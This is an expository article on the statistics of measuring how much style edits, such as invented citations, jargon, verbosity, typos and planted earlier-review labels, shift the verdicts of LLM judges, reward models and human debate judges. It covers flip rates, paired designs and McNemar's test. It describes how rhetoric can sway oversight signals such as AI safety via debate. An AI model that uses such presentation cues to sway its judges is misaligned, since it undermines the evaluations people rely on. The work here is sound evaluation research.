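# Measuring how far writing style changes a judge's verdict: study design and statistics

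## What a verdict shift is and how it can be counted

A verdict shift is the change in a judge's decisions when someone rewrites one of the answers being compared in another style without changing its content. Developers of language models often need to compare pairs of answers thousands of times, and they commonly use another language model as the judge, which researchers call LLM-as-a-judge (an LLM is a large language model). The verdicts are used to rank models on leaderboards and as training signals. In some settings the judge is a person. For example, in AI safety via debate, a proposed method, two models argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. Either kind of judge may respond to how an answer is written as well as to what it says.

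To measure how much rhetoric still moves a judge that has been told to ignore it, a study needs to compare the judge's verdicts on styled answers with its verdicts on plain versions of the same answers. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) added invented citations and scholarly jargon to the wrong answers to 500 questions and left the right answers plain. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right answer on 78.8% of the questions, and on 90.6% when its prompt warned about appeals to authority. The warning helped, but the errors on the remaining 9.4% are hard to interpret, because the judge never saw the same questions without the citations and might have got some of them wrong anyway.

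In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge one debate each about a detective story. Some debates were plain, and in the others one side was rewritten to use jargon, fallacies, extra length or anchoring (placing information early so that it influences how people judge what follows). Judgments moved toward the side with the rhetoric by 8.6 percentage points. That figure is for rhetoric preselected for its effect on LLM judges, since the researchers kept only debates in which the rewrite had already won over at least one of six LLM judges and put off none.

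### Judges, items and style edits

The *judge* is the model or person that gives the verdict. An *item* is one question with the answers or arguments to be judged. A *style edit* is a rewrite meant to change presentation but not content, and the *targeted answer* is the answer that gets the edit.

The definition includes the words "meant to" because a style edit may also change the content. The verbosity edit that Liu and colleagues used gave the speaker an additional supporting reason, so some of its effect may be a response to content. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) added lines such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" to moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum. They point out that a model that changes its verdict in response could be making sensible use of new information. Two reviewers also checked 100 of their edited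 texts and found the core conflict intact in every one. Researchers need some check of this kind before they can attribute a shift to style.

How often style changes a verdict also depends on the rival answer. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a test that compared a version with Markdown formatting to a plain-prose version of the same content. On 30 such pairs, four of five LLM judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, against 57% for two human annotators. Because the content was the same, the judges had only formatting to go on. The same formatting might change far fewer verdicts if the rival answer had different content.

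### Four kinds of verdict

The simplest verdict is a forced choice between two answers, A and B, though many prompts also allow a tie. A judge can instead score each answer, say from 1 to 10, without seeing the other. Some software also lets researchers read the probability that the model assigns to "A" just before it answers.

The choice among these can change the result a great deal. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (*Pairwise or Pointwise?*, 2025) took answers that had lost a comparison and made them more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of direct comparisons but only 9% of the time when it scored each answer separately. They conclude that separate scoring is more robust. They edited only the losing answers, so they could not detect styles that would make a winning answer lose.

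Scores may also be coarser than direct comparisons. When the same researchers compared answers of matched quality, the two scores were identical for 85% to 93% of pairs, while judges in direct comparison declared a tie for only 2% to 7%. Identical scores are correct for such pairs, but a scale that produces them so often can also miss a real preference. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of judges of recorded speech, one judge's scores were at the top of the scale and did not change when the clips got louder, yet in direct comparison it preferred the louder clip at a rate of 0.591, with ties counted as half.

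Forced choices have the opposite fault, because they make a slight preference look like a firm decision. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found that two judges picked winners between answers whose average scores differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10.

Ties need a counting rule. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) counts a tie as half a win but any move to or from a tie as a full flip, so an item that goes from a tie to a win adds one flip and half a win. Counting each kind of flip separately can also help, because a single flip rate doesn't show which kind is more common. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), judges decided which of two people, if either, a passage supported. Typos, slang and missing punctuation changed verdicts from "neither" to a named person up to 120 times as often as from a named person to "neither".

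### Flip rate and net shift

A hypothetical study with forced choices makes the main quantities concrete. One judge sees 400 items, each in a plain and a styled version. A random draw for each item decides which answer comes first, and the order stays the same in both versions. The judge's verdicts fall into four groups:

| | Styled version: picks targeted answer | Styled version: picks the other | Total |
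|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain version: picks targeted answer** | 190 | 14 | 204 |
| **Plain version: picks the other** | 34 | 162 | 196 |
| **Total** | 224 | 176 | 400 |

The *flip rate* is the share of items whose verdict differs between the two versions. Statisticians call these items *discordant pairs*. Here there are 14 + 34 = 48 of them out of 400 items, so the flip rate is 12%. The *net shift* is the change in the share of verdicts for the targeted answer. That share rises from 51% (204 items) to 56% (224 items), so the net shift is +5 percentage points.

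The net shift can be calculated from the flip rate and the direction of the flips. Of the 48 flips, 34 went toward the styled answer and 14 away from it, a surplus of 20, or 42% of all flips. Multiplying the 12% flip rate by this 42% gives the 5-point net shift. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) derives a similar product for multiple-choice tests with reordered options. In those tests, a common bias score equals the share of questions whose answer changes, multiplied by how unevenly the changing answers fall on the option letters.

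The flip rate and the net shift can't be inferred from each other. If the 48 flips had split 24 to 24, the flip rate would still be 12%, but the net shift would be zero. A net shift of +5 points could come from 20 flips, all toward the styled answer, or from 200 flips that split 110 to 90. A student whose essay the judge is grading has reason to care about the flip rate, because any flip could be theirs. The net shift is the relevant measure for someone who worries that debaters will learn to win through rhetoric.

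*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), an early demonstration of the gap, reports that compressing models mostly changed their accuracy by 2% or less but flipped up to 13.6% of individual answers.

Published work sometimes confuses the share of verdicts that flip with the difference between selection rates. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) defines a "verdict shift rate" as the proportion of verdicts that flip when two labels trade places, but it calculates a difference between selection rates. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when that answer was labeled "new" and the second "old", and 42% of the time with the labels reversed, which the paper reports as +30%. The share of verdicts that flipped could be anywhere from 30% to 86%, depending on how the verdicts pair up across the two labelings.

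That 30 is also on a different scale from the 8.6 points in the debate study. Liu and colleagues compare debates in which side A has the rhetoric with debates in which side B has it, then halve the difference to get the effect of styling one side. They can't report a flip rate because each person judged only one debate.

### Flips that would have happened anyway

A language model can give different verdicts on an identical prompt, so style may not have caused all 48 flips. *Repeat disagreement* is the share of items whose verdict differs when the judge receives the same prompt twice. In the example, it is 5% for the plain version and 6% for the styled one. The *excess flip rate* is the flip rate minus repeat disagreement. With repeat disagreement averaged over the two versions, it is 12 − 5.5 = 6.5 percentage points. Chance flips in either direction raise the flip rate, but they tend to cancel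 in the net shift.

The excess flip rate can be calculated for some older models from *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which reports how often a verdict survived an edit and how often it survived a plain repeat. When a fake citation was added to one answer, GPT-4o kept its verdict 78.7% of the time, against 92.5% for a repeat, so the excess flip rate is 13.8 points. For emotional wording, the figures were 69.9% and 99.8%, an excess of 29.9 points. Neither excess shows whether the edit helped or hurt the answer. Emotional wording probably hurt it, since the judges generally preferred text without emotion.

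Comparing such figures across papers requires checking the formulas, because Ayyagari and Yagubyan both report a "flip rate" but calculate it differently. Suppose a judge decides an item 8 to 2 over ten identical runs. Ayyagari counts the pairs of runs that disagree, which is 16 out of 45, or 36%. Yagubyan counts the runs in the minority, which is 2 out of 10, or 20%. Both are measuring what this report calls repeat disagreement, but only Ayyagari's formula matches the definition above. So the averages they report, 4.9% for Ayyagari's main judge on one benchmark and 13.6% for Yagubyan's two judges, aren't directly comparable.

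van Nuenen and Sachdeva use a third method: they ran each unedited dilemma three times and counted the share without a unanimous verdict, 8.3%. Their study is still one of the few to put flips, chance and direction side by side:

- Small surface edits, such as a changed trivial detail, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, with roughly equal traffic in both directions.
- Retelling the dilemma from another point of view flipped 24.3%.
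- Persuasive additions flipped 10.8%. The most effective one, a remark that other people blamed the narrator, raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 points.

They read the surface edits as noise because 7.5% is below 8.3%, but that benchmark is a little too high. The 8.3% is the share of cases in which three runs were not unanimous. When only two of three runs agree, two of the three possible pairs differ, so 8.3% corresponds to a disagreement rate of about 5.5% between any two runs. Since 7.5% is above that rate, the surface edits may have had a small effect.

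### Accuracy and probability

If the items have known right answers, a study can also report the *change in accuracy*, which depends on which answers received the edit. If the targeted answer in the 400-item example is always wrong, accuracy falls from 49% to 44%. If it is always right, accuracy rises from 51% to 56%. If it is right on half the items and the edit shifts verdicts equally in both halves, accuracy doesn't change, even though the judge's verdicts shifted just as much. Liu and colleagues separated the verdict shift from the change in accuracy by giving the rhetoric sometimes to the side accusing the real culprit and sometimes to the side accusing an innocent suspect. Accuracy cannot change by more than the flip rate, because an item with an unchanged verdict is right in both versions or wrong in both. Ok and colleagues state this limit for reordered options, and the same reasoning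 applies here.

The *change in probability* can show an edit's effect even when the verdict stays the same. Suppose a style edit raises the judge's probability of picking the targeted answer from 0.55 to 0.70. A judge that always outputs its more likely option gives the same verdict both times, so the item doesn't count as a flip. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends using these probabilities when a model answers immediately, because they remove the noise from sampling a single answer. They are less useful when a judge writes out its reasoning first, because the final probability then depends on the reasoning it produced in that run. For those judges, Miller recommends repeated runs.

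### Standard error, confidence interval, power and clustering

The 400 items are a sample of all the items a researcher might have used, and another 400 would give somewhat different counts. The *standard error* describes how far an estimate typically varies from one such sample to the next. For a share *s* of *n* independent items, it is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). With a flip rate of 0.12 and 400 items, the standard error is about 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points. A *95% confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, here from 8.8% to 15.2%. Intervals built this way contain the true value in about 95 samples out of 100. The net shift needs a different formula that uses the pairing of the two versions.

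*Power* is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually plan for 80%, which is also the standard level in *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations. The smallest effect a study would detect with that probability is its *minimum detectable effect*. The debate study had low power to detect the effect of each kind of rhetoric separately. Its pooled estimate of 8.6 points has a confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2, which excludes zero. The estimate for verbosity alone is larger, at 11.1 points, but far fewer people saw those debates and its interval runs from −0.8 to 22.3. None of the four kinds of rhetoric reached statistical significance on its own, but this is only weak evidence that any of them is harmless.

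All of this assumes independent observations. Data are *clustered* when observations come in groups whose members resemble one another, such as several paraphrases of one question or several runs on one item. Ten runs on one item give much less information about items in general than single runs on ten items. Miller found that allowing for clustering roughly tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage. One remedy is to estimate uncertainty by resampling whole questions, keeping each question's paraphrases together, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. The debate study's 68 debates all come from four detective stories, and its main statistical model has no term for the story, so the interval from 2.9 to 14.2 points is probably too narrow for debates in general.

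## Comparing two styled versions of the same argument

In a within-item design, the same judge decides every item twice, once with the plain version of the targeted answer and once with the styled version. The 400-item example works this way. In a between-item design, the judge sees the plain version of the targeted answer for some items and the styled version for others. Both designs estimate the same net shift, but the within-item estimate is usually much more precise for the same number of verdicts.

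Language models suit the design well because a model can judge each version in a separate conversation, with no memory of the other. People who have already judged a debate will often repeat their verdict when they read it again in livelier prose, so the second verdict is poor evidence about style. In the detective-story study, Liu and colleagues had each person judge only one debate. A study with people can still pair by item if some people read the plain version of a debate, others read the styled version, and the researchers compare the two groups debate by debate. This cancels differences between debates but leaves differences between readers in the comparison.

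The two versions should differ only in the edit, so researchers keep the prompt, the order of the answers and the judge's settings the same for both. When the judge runs on a company's servers, they can also alternate between judging plain and styled versions, so that an unannounced update to the model affects both about equally.

### Why pairing makes the estimate precise

Count a verdict as 1 if the judge picks the targeted answer and 0 if it picks the other. Let *X* be the verdict on the plain version of an item and *Y* the verdict on the styled version. The difference *Y* − *X* is +1 for a flip toward the styled answer, −1 for a flip away from it and 0 for no flip. Its average over all items is the net shift, and its spread follows from a standard identity:

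Var(*Y* − *X*) = Var(*X*) + Var(*Y*) − 2 Cov(*X*, *Y*)

The variance, Var, is the square of the standard deviation. The covariance, Cov, is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and low together. Dividing the variance of the difference by the number of items and taking the square root gives the standard error of the net shift.

In a between-item study, *X* and *Y* come from different questions, so their covariance is zero and the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances. In a within-item study, an answer good enough to win in plain form will usually win in styled form too, and a very poor answer will lose in both. The covariance is then large, and subtracting it twice from that sum makes the variance of the difference smaller.

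In the 400-item example, the variance is 0.51 × 0.49 = 0.250 for the plain verdicts and 0.56 × 0.44 = 0.246 for the styled ones. The judge picked the targeted answer both times on 190 items, a share of 0.475. If the two verdicts had been unrelated, that share would have been about 0.51 × 0.56 = 0.286. The covariance is the difference between these shares, 0.475 − 0.286 = 0.189. The variance of the difference between verdicts is therefore 0.250 + 0.246 − 2 × 0.189 = 0.118, and the standard error is √(0.118/400), or 1.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the 5-point net shift runs from about +1.6 to +8.4 points.

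An analyst who ignored the pairing would leave out the covariance and get a standard error of 3.5 points. The interval would then run from −1.9 to +11.9, which includes zero. To match the precision of the paired study, a between-item study would need about 1,690 items in each version instead of 400.

Miller derives the same result for two models that answer the same questions, and shows that the covariance comes only from stable differences between questions. If a judge's verdicts are partly random from run to run, pairing doesn't remove that randomness.

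The choice of interval can matter just as much with real data. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 classify 219 items from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. It classified each item twice, once with no earlier verdict and once with a wrong label presented as the result of an earlier review. Accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, a drop of 7.8 points with a paired interval from 3.2 to 12.3. Treating the two sets of verdicts as separate samples would give an interval from a drop of about 16 points to a gain of 0.6. The edit added metadata rather than changing the style, but the calculation is the same.

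### McNemar's test

McNemar's test checks whether flips in one direction outnumber flips in the other by more than chance would explain. If the edit has no effect, the plain and styled readings are interchangeable, and each flip is as likely to go one way as the other. With *b* flips toward the styled answer and *c* away from it, the test statistic is

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

In the example this is (34 − 14)²/48 = 8.3. Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level, and 8.3 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.004. Some researchers subtract 1 from the gap before squaring it, which gives a more cautious 7.5. With only a handful of flips, it is more accurate to calculate the exact probability of getting a split at least that uneven from the same number of fair coin tosses.

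The statistic doesn't depend on the 352 items whose verdict stayed the same. If the same 48 flips had come from 4,000 items, χ² would still be 8.3, but the net shift would be only half a percentage point, so it makes sense to report the interval along with the test. McNemar's test also can't detect an edit that flips many verdicts equally in both directions.

Ryu and colleagues used the coin-toss version of the test in their study of typos and slang. Under mild typos, Llama-3.1-8B changed its verdict from "neither" to a named person on 240 passages and made the opposite change on 2. For GPT-5.4 the counts were 30 and 24, a difference chance could easily produce. But the 3,822 passages came from only 42 questions, repeated with different pairs of names, so they weren't independent. The researchers therefore also checked which direction of change was more common within each question when they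 combined typos, slang and missing punctuation. For Llama, changes to a named person were more common in 41 of the 42 questions and the other was a tie, so a few unusual questions can't explain the result.

### The same comparison with scores

For judges that give scores, the analyst subtracts each item's plain score from its styled score. The mean of these differences is the estimated effect, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √*n*, where *n* is the number of items. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines an unbiased judge as one whose expected score is the same before and after an edit that preserves the content.

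Suppose 400 answers average 6.8 out of 10 in plain form and 7.0 in styled form, with a standard deviation of 1.6 in each version and a correlation of 0.8 between the two scores. The paired standard error is 0.05 and the interval runs from 0.10 to 0.30. Without pairing, the standard error is 0.11 and the interval includes zero. When both versions have the same variance, pairing reduces the variance of the estimate by a proportion equal to the correlation. (A worked example in Miller has a correlation of 0.5 and puts the reduction at a third, but the formula gives a half.)

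The shift in average score doesn't show how many decisions changed, because an edit changes more decisions when many answers score close to the threshold. Kapetanovic and colleagues also had judges score answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. Showing the judge a low score from a supposed earlier review lowered the average score by 0.25 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.23 for Qwen2.5-7B, but the acceptance rate fell by 3.1 percentage points for Llama and 8.9 for Qwen.

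### Flips among verdicts that began correct

In CALM, Ye and colleagues' method for measuring bias, the *robustness rate* is the share of verdicts that stay the same after GPT-4o edits the text, and the *consistency rate* is the share that stay the same when the judge repeats the task with no edit. When the edit added a fake citation, ChatGPT's robustness rate was 66.2% and its consistency rate was 90.6%. Claude 3.5's rates were 86.5% and 91.5%. Neither rate shows which way the verdicts changed.

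Ye and colleagues also report stronger bias on everyday preference questions than on factual ones, perhaps because the two answers in a factual pair differed more in quality. That explanation is plausible, but they tested lengthening and emotional wording only on the factual questions and fake citations only on the preference questions, so the difference could also come from the type of edit.

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 judges on up to 12 kinds of bias. Their *bias sensitivity rate* is the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong after the edit. They argue that CALM can't distinguish a biased verdict from one that was wrong all along, and that starting from correct verdicts separates the two.

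But because the sensitivity rate counts only verdicts that were correct on the first reading, chance alone will make it positive. Suppose a judge always gets 800 of 1,000 items right and guesses on the other 200. On the first reading, about 100 of those guesses are right, so 900 verdicts are correct. If an edit has no effect, the judge guesses again on the same 200 items. About 50 of the 100 correct guesses become wrong, so the sensitivity rate is 50/900, or 5.6%. About 50 of the 100 wrong guesses also become right, which keeps accuracy at 90%, but the sensitivity rate leaves them out.

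McNemar's test doesn't have this problem. If the judge has a probability *p* of getting an item right, and the edit doesn't change *p*, then a change from right to wrong and a change from wrong to right each have probability *p*(1 − *p*). The two counts are therefore equal on average, whatever the mix of easy and hard items. In the example both counts are 50, so χ² is zero.

Zhou and colleagues ran McNemar's test as well and published both counts, so it is possible to compare the sensitivity rate with the net change in accuracy:

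| Judge | Sensitivity rate | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 35.2% | 1,087 | 118 | 21.5 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 12.4% | 437 | 340 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.8% | 444 | 222 | 4.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama | 11.4% | 288 | 243 | 1.5 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 10.2% | 384 | 291 | 2.1 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo does badly on both measures, but the stronger judges rank differently on each. Kimi has a slightly higher sensitivity rate than DeepSeek-R1, but its accuracy fell less than half as much. For the Skywork model, the difference between 288 and 243 isn't significant (p = 0.056), even though its sensitivity rate of 11.4% has a narrow confidence interval, from 10.2% to 12.7%. The interval is narrow because the study is large, and its width doesn't indicate whether the flips came from bias.

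Studies of self-preference, the tendency of language models to favor their own answers, face a similar problem. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated the measurements of four well-known papers and added a comparison that controls for the judge's uncertainty. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

### A neutral edit of similar size

The Skywork model's verdicts flipped often in both directions, probably because rewriting an answer changes many small things besides the intended one, and some of those changes raise the score while others lower it. Sampling randomness can't explain the flips, because Skywork is a reward model, which computes a score directly from the text and gives practically the same score every time. Repeating the unedited prompt wouldn't reveal the effect of the unintended changes.

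A neutral edit can. The researcher makes a third version of each item, with a rewrite of about the same length and extent that has no persuasive purpose, such as a plain paraphrase. The effect of style is then the shift from the styled edit minus the shift from the neutral one. Since both shifts start from the same plain version, that version drops out of the subtraction:

(styled − plain) − (neutral − plain) = styled − neutral

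The researcher can use McNemar's test to compare verdicts on the styled and neutral versions directly. The plain version still helps show how much rewriting alone matters.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's small surface edits to moral dilemmas are a control of this kind. The persuasive additions flipped verdicts only about 3 percentage points more often than these edits did.

Labels need a neutral control too. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) attached irrelevant placebo labels to pairs of answers from the same model and measured how far judges moved toward the favored label. A judge that ignored the labels would score near zero, but Llama scored 0.18, Gemma and Zephyr 0.42, and Mistral 0.49. A researcher who tested only meaningful labels might have attributed all such movement to what the labels meant.

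### Rewriting twice

It is hard to write a neutral edit that has the same side effects as a styled one. A model asked to make an answer longer may also correct typos, add headings or smooth out an odd phrase, and a judge may reward those changes. *RATE* (Reber et al., 2024) deals with this by rewriting twice. To test the effect of length on a short answer, the researcher has a language model rewrite it to be long, then rewrite the long version to be short again. The researcher then compares the two rewrites and sets the original aside. Both have been through the rewriter, so the corrected typos and smoothed phrases should appear in both.

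Suppose a judge gives the original 6.0, the long rewrite 6.9 and the shortened rewrite 6.5. Comparing the long rewrite with the original would give a length effect of 0.9. Comparing it with the shortened rewrite gives 0.4, and the researcher attributes the other 0.5 to the rewriter. If the original answer is long, the model shortens it and then lengthens it again, and the researcher compares those two versions. Averaging over both kinds of answer gives the overall effect.

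The paper tested length, sentiment, complexity and helpfulness on reward models and found significant differences between the single-rewrite and double-rewrite estimates. The double rewrite still assumes that the second pass adds no important side effects beyond those of the first. Each extra pass can also lose or change content, so checking the content matters more here than with a single rewrite.

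### An edit that should change the verdict

A low flip rate is a good sign only if the judge would notice a change in content. A judge that always picked the first answer would never flip under a style edit. To rule this out, a study can include edits that should reverse the verdict, such as replacing a correct conclusion with a wrong one.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on medical conversations. For each conversation, they took one grading criterion, had a language model write one reply that met it and another that broke it, and reviewed the pair by hand. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, then graded each reply as pass or fail. It graded both replies correctly in 186 of 493 pairs (37.7%), gave both the same grade in 219 (44.4%), and got both wrong in the other 88.

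This judge responds somewhat to content, with 186 flips in the right direction and 88 in the wrong one. But its net shift is only 20 points, compared with 100 for a perfect judge. A style edit that moved the same judge by 5 points would have a quarter of the effect of completely reversing the relevant content. The test itself may have caused some of the failures, because the replies were machine-written and the researchers acknowledge that some criteria may have been ambiguous. Some of the 88 wrong-way flips may also be due to chance, because the models ran at a temperature of 1.0, at which answers vary from run to run.

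In a second test, the researchers kept each reply the same and reversed the criterion. The verdict flipped for only 16.8% of one model's replies and 32.2% of another's. Most of the remaining replies failed both the original criterion and its reverse. This could mean the judge largely ignored the criterion, though a reply that never mentions a topic might reasonably fail both "recommends X" and "advises against X".

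### Cues on the better and the worse answer

When one answer is known to be better, the meaning of a change in accuracy depends on which answer was styled. Ye and colleagues found that emotional wording usually lowered accuracy when they added it to the better answer and tended to raise it when they added it to the worse one. If they had styled only the worse answers, emotional wording would have seemed to make judges more accurate. Of the emotions they tried, fear had the largest effect and cheerfulness the smallest.

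Testing both placements makes it possible to separate two effects. Let *s* be the judge's attraction to the styled answer and *g* any general effect of the edit on accuracy, for instance because florid prose makes both answers harder to compare. If the attraction is about equally strong in both placements, then

change in accuracy with the cue on the better answer = *g* + *s*

change in accuracy with the cue on the worse answer = *g* − *s*

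Suppose accuracy rises by 3 points when the cue is on the better answer and falls by 7 when it is on the worse one. Half the difference between the two changes gives *s* = 5, and half their sum gives *g* = −2. The style therefore shifts the judge's verdicts toward the styled answer by 5 points, and the edit also lowers overall accuracy by 2 points. A study that put the cue only on worse answers would report the 7-point fall but could not separate these two effects.

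Zhou and colleagues always remove the style cue from the better answer and add it to the worse one. This strongly tests whether style can mislead a judge, but a judge can also score well by penalizing the cue. To make some judges resist the cues, they trained them on examples in which the cue appeared on wrong answers. One of these judges, a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B, had the lowest sensitivity rate of all the trained judges, at 9.3%. Its accuracy was 77.2% on the original pairs and 83.7% on the edited ones, whereas a judge that ignored style would have scored about the same on both. It may have learned to treat the cue as a sign of a bad answer, in which case it would do worse on good answers that are confident or well formatted.

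Researchers can also vary the cue itself. *Inside the Unfair Judge* used a positive and a negative version of each cue, such as a note attributing the answer to a respected or a disliked kind of author. If both notes lower the score, the judge is probably reacting to the presence of a note. If one raises the score and the other lowers it, the wording affects the verdict.

### Checking that the content survived

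All of these comparisons assume that the edit did not change the content. Researchers have checked this in several ways, some of them weak. Ryu and colleagues relied on their rules for adding typos, which never add, remove or reorder content words, and had no human readers confirm that the meaning survived. In their task the judge had to match a passage to one of two named people, and typos could turn "Debra Reeves" into "Derba Reevea", so in some cases the edit may have damaged the information the judge needed.

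Zhou and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Pro instead of people to judge each pair after the style edit, and kept the pair only if Gemini still preferred the answer that humans had originally preferred. This removed 42% of the pairs with a length edit, leaving 291 of 500. Some of those edits had presumably damaged the content, but in other cases Gemini may have chosen the longer answer because of its length. The filter would then have removed the items on which length has the most effect, and the remaining items would understate the effect of style, at least for judges similar to Gemini. The debate study had the opposite problem because it kept only the rhetoric that had already persuaded an LLM judge.

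The filter may also make the edited pairs easier than the originals, because it keeps only pairs that a strong judge gets right after the edit and doesn't require the judge to get the originals right. This could explain some of the flips from wrong to right and part of the improvement in the specially trained judges.

The same researchers used GPT-4o to filter their training examples, and it removed 11.9%. To test whether the choice of model mattered, they repeated the check with a second model, which agreed with GPT-4o on 83.7% of examples. A model that approved every example would have agreed on 88.1%, though the researchers took the 83.7% as reassuring.

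A more informative check is to show human readers both versions, without telling them which is the original, and ask whether either contains a claim or reason that the other lacks. The result limits how much of the measured effect could come from changed content. If readers find that 3% of edits altered the content, those items can account for at most 3 percentage points of the flip rate and 3 percentage points of the net shift.

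Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's reviewers found no faults in a sample of 100 edits, but this doesn't prove that all the edits were sound. If 3% of them were faulty, a random sample of 100 would still contain no faulty ones about 5% of the time. A 3% error rate would matter, because their most effective edit shifted verdicts by only 4.3 points.

### Comparing groups when scores have a ceiling

Researchers often want to know whether style moves one group more than another, for instance a judge told to ignore rhetoric and a judge without that instruction. The difference between the two shifts, which economists call a difference-in-differences, needs its own confidence interval. Kapetanovic and colleagues added a warning to disregard earlier reviews. The wrong label lowered accuracy by an average of 7.8 points without the warning and caused no average change with it. The interval for this improvement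 runs from 1.8 to 13.7 points. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the fall to 5.5 points, but the interval for that improvement runs from −4.1 to 8.2, so step-by-step reasoning may not have helped.

With scores, a limit at the top of the scale can create a difference between groups that isn't real. Suppose a style edit makes every answer seem exactly one point better to the judge, on a scale from 1 to 10. Half of the weak answers have a plain score of 5 and half have 6. Half of the strong answers have 9 and half have 10:

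| | Mean score, plain | Mean score, styled | Recorded shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak answers** | 5.5 | 6.5 | +1.0 |
| **Strong answers** | 9.5 | 10.0 | +0.5 |

The strong answers that already scored 10 can't go any higher, so style appears to matter half as much for strong answers. Style can also appear to affect a generous judge less than a strict one for the same reason. If telling a judge to ignore rhetoric makes it more generous overall, its scores will have less room to rise, and the instruction will seem to have reduced the effect of rhetoric.

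Forced choices have a similar limit. If a judge already picks the targeted answer on 95% of plain items, style can add at most 5 points. *Event-Study Designs for Discrete Outcomes with Latent Transition Heterogeneity* (2026) shows that the usual assumption behind difference-in-differences, that both groups would have changed by the same amount, generally fails for outcomes with limits. The assumption can predict impossible values. For example, if one group goes from 60% to 75%, a group that starts at 90% should reach 105%. The paper proposes comparing cases that start at the same value. For style edits, this would mean taking answers that each judge scored 7 in plain form and measuring what share moved to 8 or 9 when styled.

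Another approach is a Tobit model, a regression that treats a score at the end of the scale as "at least this high" or "at most this low". *The As-If Machine* (2026) used one to check whether AI-written personal scenarios had changed people's attitudes to policy risks by more than the rating scales could show. In its second study, the scenarios increased the share of people at the top of the scale by 7 to 11 percentage points, and the Tobit estimates were larger than the ordinary ones. In the first study, there was no evidence that the ceiling had hidden an effect. The correction assumes a distribution for opinions beyond the end of the scale, usually a bell curve, so it becomes less trustworthy as more scores reach the limit.

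A simpler check is to leave out the items near the ceiling. In the experiments with scores from 0 to 5, Kapetanovic and colleagues looked at the 60 combinations of judge and task whose average score before the edit was between 3.0 and 4.5. Scores still fell in 50 of them, by 0.23 on average, so the ceiling can't be the whole explanation.

Rounding can cause the same problem in the middle of a scale. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) gives the example of an answer with an underlying score of 2.2 on a scale where anything above 2.5 becomes a 3. Two features each add 0.2. Either one alone gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, but both together give 2.6, which rounds to 3. The features appear to reinforce each other in the recorded scores, although their effects on the underlying score only add up.

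Researchers can avoid part of the problem by reporting both the average score and the share of scores at or below each point on the scale. *Efficient Inference for Distributional Treatment Effects with Partially Observed Outcomes* (2026) describes a case in which the share of answers with the lowest rating falls by 10 percentage points while the median stays the same. A table of these shares also shows when most scores are already at the top.

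### Edits and natural differences in style

Researchers can also study style without editing anything, by collecting pairs of answers that people or models wrote in the ordinary way and checking whether judges favor the longer or more confident one. This takes little effort, and the styles are ones that judges actually encounter. But longer answers may also be better. If people who know more about a subject also write more about it, a judge that looks only at quality will still tend to pick longer answers.

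Statistically correcting verdicts for length can make them less accurate if length correlates with quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) simulated judges with a known bias toward length and corrected their verdicts. In the main simulation, the correction improved the results only while the true correlation between length and quality stayed below 0.50. Above that, it removed more real information about quality than bias. For a mildly biased judge, the correction began to make the results worse at a correlation of 0.22. In practice, estimating this correlation requires an independent measure of quality.

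Edits avoid the problem because the researcher decides which answer gets the style, but the edited text may not resemble what people write. Ryu and colleagues used a typo rule that could be set to affect between 10% and 100% of words, and treated 30% as closest to real messages. At that level, the typos flipped 10.7% of verdicts for the most fragile judge and 1.2% for the most robust. They acknowledge that rule-based noise doesn't fully capture the mistakes people make, and that they added it to model-written text, which is cleaner than most human writing.

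A model told to make an argument "more assertive" may produce a caricature that judges easily discount, or a polish that few human debaters could match. One remedy is to measure the style of a sample of real arguments, for example by counting hedges or citations per hundred words, and to keep the edits within the range found there. The net shift in verdicts then measures the effect of a style change that a judge could plausibly encounter.

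## Repeating the same prompt to measure chance flips

Judges vary so much in how often their verdicts change when the same prompt is repeated that a flip rate of 8% can be a real effect for one judge and chance for another.

### Why identical prompts get different verdicts

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. The *temperature* setting controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1 the software follows the model's probabilities, so a judge that gives "A" a probability of 0.7 picks A in about 70% of runs. If the judge writes an explanation first, the software draws those tokens at random too, and different explanations can lead to different verdicts.

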